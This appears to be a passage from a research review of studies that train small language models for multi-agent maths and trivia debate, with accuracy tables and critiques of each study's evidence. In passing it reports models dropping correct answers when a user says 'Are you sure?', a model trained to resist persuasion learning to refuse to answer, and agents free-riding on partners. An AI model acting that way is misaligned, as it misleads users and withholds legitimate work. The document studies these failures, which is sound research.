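### Training for debate compared with training alone

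Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, come closest to testing whether training models for discussion adds anything to training them individually, although they present the study mainly as an efficient way to improve small models. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 model.

In their procedure, three generators answer a maths problem, then three critics read the answers and write their own. The generators train first, alone. The critics then train on problems that include the generators' answers, so the two groups do not learn together.

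Apart from a small bonus for brevity, a critic's learning signal is twice the difference between its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of generators that were right. If all three generators are wrong, a correct critic gets +2 and a wrong one gets 0. If all three are right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2.

Subtracting the share of correct generators from the critic's training signal probably adds less incentive to correct others than it seems to, because that share is fixed before the critic responds. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, subtracting a fixed amount makes learning more or less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. The experiment fits this. Critics trained with the ordinary signal brought the team to 41.1%, and critics trained with the new one brought it to 41.9%, a difference that could be chance.

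Pulici and colleagues also ran the same two-round procedure with models trained only to solve problems alone. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Alone | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.1 | 39.9 | 3.8 |
| DeepScaleR-LoRA, trained alone | 36.9 | 40.5 | 3.6 |
| STILL-3-LoRA, trained alone | 36.3 | 41.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepScaleR, trained alone on more data | 39.3 | 44.3 | 5.0 |
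| Generators and critics trained for debate | 36.7 | 41.9 | 5.2 |

STILL-3-LoRA is the most informative comparison for the team trained to debate. It was apparently trained on the same collection of maths problems, and in both cases training changed only a small set of added weights. STILL-3-LoRA gained 5.0 points from debate, and the team trained to debate gained 5.2. Each gain has a standard error of about half a point, so the two are indistinguishable.

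Pulici and colleagues emphasise that their critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model. This is only slightly above the original model's 18.5%. The measure also favours teams with weaker generators, because they leave more errors to correct. DeepScaleR, for example, had the lowest rate (16.9%) but the highest accuracy. The trained critics were only 5.2 points more accurate than the generators, so they must also have changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

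The original model's gain is evidence that debate can help models that weren't trained for it. It does not show that the discussion beat a vote, because the scores average the agents' individual answers, and a critic that adopted the most common answer might have gained as much. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their method with voting using the same amount of computation.

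The result counts against a strong version of the improvement claim. Training for debate helped, but solo practice on similar problems helped about as much, and solo practice on more data helped more. The result also fits the skill claim, since solo practice may make a model better at recognising a good solution without making it more cooperative.

### Small models and short answers

The two best-known studies used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Park and colleagues mostly used compressed versions. Their trained agents had at most 300 tokens for a maths answer and 250 for language inference, which leaves little room for a real argument. The limit does not explain the untrained agents' poor results, because they did not improve from turn to turn even with 600 tokens.

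Later work has mainly introduced new methods instead of repeating these experiments. The largest model in them is the 14-billion-parameter one in the planner-and-reasoner study. The corrected method's lead over solo training was slightly larger at that size than at 7 billion parameters (4.4 points versus 3.4), but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models collaborate better after training if they are better at following instructions. A much stronger model might need less training if it already objects to mistakes that Llama-3-8B would have praised.

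All the tasks have answers that a program or a trained verifier can grade. ACC-Collab depends on this because it needs a known answer to steer towards. When people discuss a plan or a piece of writing, much of the work is deciding what would count as a good result, and these training methods have no obvious way to reward that.

Finally, every model in these experiments had already been through instruction tuning or similar training. A study could give base checkpoints the same joint training. If they caught up, whatever instruction tuning adds would be helpful for learning to debate but not necessary. If they didn't, despite solving the problems equally well alone, the case that debate depends on a cooperative habit learned before joint training would be much stronger.

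## Experiments that train one model for debate or test it with unfamiliar partners

When two models debate better after training together, they may have become more willing to work with a partner, better at judging what a partner writes, or just used to each other. Researchers can separate these explanations by training one model without a partner, or by pairing a trained model with one it did not train with.

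The results mostly suggest that good judgement about when to change an answer matters more than willingness to change it. The released models in these studies already accepted corrections fairly readily, and training them only to accept more corrections did not make them more accurate. In the study that comes closest to testing debate without instruction tuning, base checkpoints learned to benefit from debate, although their training text probably included a lot of instruction-like material.

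### Choosing between two of its own answers

Liu and colleagues, who added an agent's own critique to the urn model, also developed a way to train the ability to critique using only one model. For each maths problem, the model writes eight answers and receives +1 for each right one and −1 for each wrong one, as in ordinary solo training. A program then puts two of the eight into a new prompt, one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as a reply from "another agent". The model writes four or eight more answers, which are rewarded in the same way.

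The program can choose the two responses at random, in which case some pairs agree. Alternatively, "frequency pairing" takes one response that reached the model's most common answer and one that reached its second most common, so the model always has a disagreement to settle. The program shuffles the order of the two responses because the most common answer is more often right, and the model might otherwise learn to pick whichever came first.

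The model gets no reward for helping or agreeing with a partner, but the prompt does describe good collaboration. Its instructions are to find the points of conflict, criticise them step by step, concede if the other answer is right, and otherwise defend its own.

Liu and colleagues then had five copies of each trained model answer problems from four maths benchmarks and revise once after reading one another's responses. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for a vote on the first answers and for the debate.

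| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo only | 32.8 → 33.6 | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 53.6 |
| Solo and debate, random pairs | 33.6 → 35.8 | 53.7 → 55.6 | 56.4 → 60.0 |
| Solo and debate, frequency pairs | 34.1 → 35.8 | 54.2 → 57.7 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

Debate changed the accuracy of the solo-trained models by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.6 points. With frequency pairing, debate raised accuracy by 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points. Pulici and colleagues found almost no such difference between solo training and debate training, but they did not compare debate with a vote.

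The models trained for debate also had more practice than the solo-trained ones. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues stopped the debate training of Qwen3-4B-Base after 125 steps instead of 200. By then it had produced about 384,000 practice responses, compared with about 410,000 for the solo-trained version. Its opening vote was slightly less accurate (51.8% against 52.8%), but it scored 55.8% after debate, nearly three points more than the solo-trained version. Extra practice probably does not explain the gain, so this is some of the best evidence for the improvement claim.

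The size of the gain is less certain. The average gives equal weight to four benchmarks, but three are maths contests with about 100 problems in total, while the fourth has 500. On those 500 problems, debate changed the accuracy of the frequency-trained models by only 0.3, −1.1 and 0.2 points.

The debate also produces ten answers per problem, while the vote uses five. In a separate test, the frequency-trained 8B model averaged 65.0% with a vote among 32 answers to each contest problem and four to each of the others, compared with 61.6% in debate. But that vote used different evaluation software and about three times as many answers per contest problem as the debate, so a vote among ten answers would be a fairer comparison.

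### How close this comes to a test without instruction tuning

Two of the three starting models are explicitly base checkpoints. The third, Qwen2.5-3B, has no "Instruct" in its name and is probably one too. They went from text prediction to training with rewards for correct answers, without instruction tuning in between. They still learned to benefit from debate, so instruction tuning does not seem necessary for learning to do so.

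Liu and colleagues did not test whether base checkpoints can debate without further training. The nearest substitutes are the solo-trained versions, which had learned to solve problems and finish with a readable answer, but not to use a peer's work. Their poor results fit the idea that debate needs more than problem-solving ability.

However, the solo-trained 4B model did improve on the vote in some kinds of debate. It gained 2.6 points when each agent read only some of the other answers, and 2.9 points when a central agent combined them. The debate-trained version gained 5.2 and 5.5 points in the same conditions. The solo-trained model could evidently use its peers' answers to some extent, and reading all of them at once may have contributed to its failure in other debates.

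The base checkpoints had also probably seen a lot of instruction-like text. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes an attempt to train base models by reinforcement learning without first showing them sample replies. This worked with Qwen2.5 but failed with Llama 3's base models, which gave inconsistent answers. The researchers suspect the difference comes from Qwen2.5's training text, which included questions and answers written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models and may have given it "native instruction-following capabilities".

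*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports that Qwen2.5 base models answered every question in its test even without a template, the formatting that marks out a question and the place for a reply. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one, and the researchers call it "a nearly pure base model".

The Qwen3 checkpoints have a similar history. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba used several Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of training text, including text in question-answering and instruction formats. Qwen3's base checkpoints could therefore have picked up some of an assistant's habits before any tuning. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-V3-Base would be more informative, although the failure with Llama 3 suggests that a base model trained on less assistant-like text might be harder to train this way.

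One published discussion shows what may be a leftover habit of text prediction. Five copies of the debate-trained 4B model had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One copy then identified the coefficient of k, which the problem had not asked for, and gave 2 as its final answer. In later rounds, copies began their replies with "What is the coefficient of k?" as if it were part of the problem, and more of them answered incorrectly.

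Liu and colleagues blame the length of the wrong responses. In the first round, wrong responses averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227, so the wrong ones took up most of what the agents read. Even after training for debate, the model still sometimes followed a long wrong response.

### What the debate-trained model does differently

Debate training apparently made the agents better at deciding when to change their answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the solo-trained version changed 5.3% of answers from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. For the frequency-trained version, the figures were 9.4% and 2.2%. If training had only made the agents more willing to change their answers, they would also have changed more from right to wrong.

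Their written criticism improved less. Liu and colleagues had a language model grade critiques on a nine-point scale, and the average rose from 3.17 to 3.74. Most of the increase came from more specific criticism and better engagement with peers, which the training prompt had asked for. The score for correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3.

On one contest, AIME 2024, the correctness score hardly changed (0.46 to 0.47), but corrections more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.7% of answers. The model may have become better at recognising good solutions but not at explaining what is wrong with bad ones. It may also have solved the problem again and used the peers' answers as a check.

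Shared habits are an unlikely explanation for these gains, because the model practised only on its own answers. Liu and colleagues also tested it in mixed teams of five:

| Team | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B, all solo-trained | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| Three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B, all debate-trained | 50.4 | 55.4 |
| Three debate-trained and two solo-trained Qwen3-4B | 54.0 | 56.9 |

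The debate-trained mixed team gained twice as much from debate as the solo-trained one. The partners were only partly unfamiliar, since all were Qwen models trained on the same maths problems.

The skill learned from maths debates carried over only weakly to other subjects, where it mostly kept debate from lowering accuracy. On four tests of common sense, medical knowledge and people's preferences, debate lowered the solo-trained model's average accuracy by 1.2 points compared with a vote, but raised that of the debate-trained models by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

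### Training on the outcome of debates

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, trained small instruction-tuned models on two-round debates among three copies of the same model. Like Subramaniam and colleagues, they used the majority's final answer in place of an answer key. In the most successful versions, the model learned to prefer responses that reached the majority's answer over those that did not.

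After this training, the agents agreed more often and were more accurate. Conforming to the majority can improve accuracy because a majority is usually right more often than a single agent. On grade-school maths, three copies of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model were unanimous 13.4% of the time before training and 43.4% afterwards. For Llama-8B, debate accuracy rose from 32.8% to 59.7% on competition maths and from 74.0% to 81.9% on grade-school maths. Training the same model only to imitate the majority's responses gave 34.1% on competition maths and 66.3% on grade-school maths.

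Much of this improvement did not depend on discussion. Llama-8B's accuracy when answering alone also rose, from 22.9% to 46.0% on competition maths. The experiments limited responses to 256 tokens, so a model could score higher just by learning to finish in time. For the small Qwen model, the share of unreadable answers fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. Samanta and colleagues found that the models still improved when tested without the limit, but the limit probably inflated the largest figures.

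Samanta and colleagues trained one version with the peers' reasoning in the prompt and another without it. This comparison is more useful because it shows what the models learned from reading their peers. The table shows the average agent's percentage accuracy on grade-school maths before and after discussion.

| Model | Trained without peers' reasoning | Trained with peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
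| Llama-3B | 65.9 → 67.9 | 66.7 → 70.6 |
| Phi-4B | 74.7 → 74.6 | 76.6 → 77.8 |
| Llama-8B | 75.8 → 78.0 | 77.7 → 81.2 |

Seeing peers' reasoning during training increased each model's gain from discussion by 1.3 to 1.9 points. With 500 test questions, each of these differences could be chance, but the gain was larger for all three models. Practice at using peers' reasoning therefore seems to help a little, but far less than the headline scores suggest.

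In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained single models on the reasoning and final answers from debates. Across six models and three benchmarks, the trained model answering alone scored an average of 1.1 points higher than three agents debating before training. Training on debates can evidently improve a model's own problem-solving, so a higher score afterwards does not by itself show that the model has learned to collaborate.

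### Training models to resist and to accept persuasion

A good debater keeps a right answer when a peer challenges it and gives up a wrong one when a peer corrects it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models in these two abilities, separately and together, in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*.

They began with conversations about trivia between two small released models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each turn, the speaker wrote several alternative replies, which created a tree of possible conversations. For some replies, the researchers prompted the speaker to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and for others to be accepting or resistant. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the branches that followed from it. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative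 replies.

The balanced version of the training used roughly equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting. Two other versions each used only one kind. In the test, a peer argued against the model's current answer, which was right in half of the cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ended with the right answer.

| Training | 8B, keeping a right answer | 8B, accepting a correction | 70B, keeping a right answer | 70B, accepting a correction |
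|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Before training, the 8B Llama model gave up right answers almost three quarters of the time. Training it to accept more made little difference, so a lack of openness was not the problem. Training it only to resist made it reject corrections too. The 70B model trained only to resist did not even get better at keeping right answers, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer.

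Balanced training improved the 70B model's ability to keep correct answers when challenged, without adding to its knowledge. The model answered 73.1% of trivia questions correctly before training and 73.2% after it. When a user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model often abandoned correct answers and its accuracy fell to 40.1%, while the trained model's accuracy was 73.4%.

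This complicates the skill claim. A model may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one and still change its answer whenever someone objects. Training it to rely on its own judgment comes close to teaching a collaborative disposition.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also predicted, with 95.9% accuracy, whether the trained 8B model would change its answer, using the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the peer's. How confident the peer sounded had no significant effect. The trained model seems to choose whichever answer it finds more plausible, which works well for trivia, where there is little reasoning to check. In maths, a peer's argument could reveal an error that those probabilities would not reflect. Without the same analysis of the untrained model, it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the training.

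The researchers then paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. Each answered alone before they took turns responding. When the 70B model was also untrained, the team's trivia accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model responded first than if it responded second, because it was then the first to read a weaker answer and defer to it. Xu and colleagues found that a stronger model did better by speaking first, but in their debates later speakers heard the earlier ones before answering.

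Balanced training of the 70B model raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and removed most of the effect of speaking order. The benefit carried over to StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions that take several steps to answer, where training raised the team's accuracy from 73.2% to 78.5% when the 70B model went first. When the 8B model went first, the untrained team already scored 78.5% and training left accuracy about the same, so training made up for the worse speaking order but did not raise the team's best score.

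The 8B partner had no additional training, so the two models had not learned to work together. The partner was partly familiar, though, because the same released model had written one side of the training conversations.

### Free-riding and unfamiliar partners

Qu and colleagues devised a method against free-riding that prepares agents for a less helpful partner. Their simplest example is a game in which two agents each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. An agent that works therefore ends up with 0.6, whatever its partner does. If its partner works 90% of the time, an idle agent receives 0.9 on average, so it does better by free-riding.

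In training, each agent faces an imaginary adversary that takes over the partner's role. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but pays a penalty for departing from how the partner really behaves. A number called τ sets the agent's level of caution, and a higher τ makes the penalty smaller. In the example, the cautious value of staying idle is:

−(1/τ) × ln(0.9 × e^(−τ) + 0.1)

This comes to 0.84 when τ is 1, so idling still looks better than working. When τ is 5, it falls to 0.45, and working becomes the better choice. The agent therefore has a reason to contribute even if it doesn't care about its partner's welfare.

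Qu and colleagues first experimented with small neural networks in a cooking game where moving carries a penalty. In all 30 runs of ordinary co-training, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work. With cautious training, both agents contributed and could work with new partners.

They then trained four released Qwen models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, to debate grade-school maths over three rounds. They tested these models in pairs of different sizes that had not trained together, and also tested each one with an untuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When two Qwen models debate, an answer counts as correct only if both are right, but when a Qwen model debates Llama, only the Qwen model's answer counts. All figures are percentages.

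| Pair | Ordinary co-training | Cautious training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B and 0.6B | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 3B | 64.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 4B | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 0.6B and 3B | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 0.6B and 4B | 71.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3B and 4B | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B with Llama | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 0.6B with Llama | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3B with Llama | 55.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 4B with Llama | 90.0 | 91.7 |

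Cautious training did better in all ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 13.8 points. With cautious training, debates that began with one right and one wrong answer were more likely to end with both agents right and less likely to end with both wrong. This suggests that ordinary co-training leaves some weaknesses that show up with a new partner.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still preliminary. They trained each model only once with each method, so the ten comparisons rest on eight trained models, and one unlucky training run could affect four of the comparisons. The published margins of error, mostly below one point, reflect only the variation between repeated tests of the same trained models.

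The study also doesn't include a pair of wholly untrained models, so it is unclear whether cautious training made the released models better partners or only avoided damage that ordinary co-training causes. Unlike the cooking game, the debates as described don't penalize agents for effort, so the gains probably come more from resisting a misleading partner than from reducing free-riding.

The 0.5B model's results show that adopting a partner's answers can sometimes help. After ordinary co-training, it was right 37.9% of the time with the weak Llama partner. With the 4B model, it must have been right at least 84.5% of the time, because an answer counted only if both agents were right. It almost certainly adopted many of the 4B model's answers to do this. The larger 3B model scored lower with the same partner (70.6%), perhaps because it kept more of its own wrong answers.
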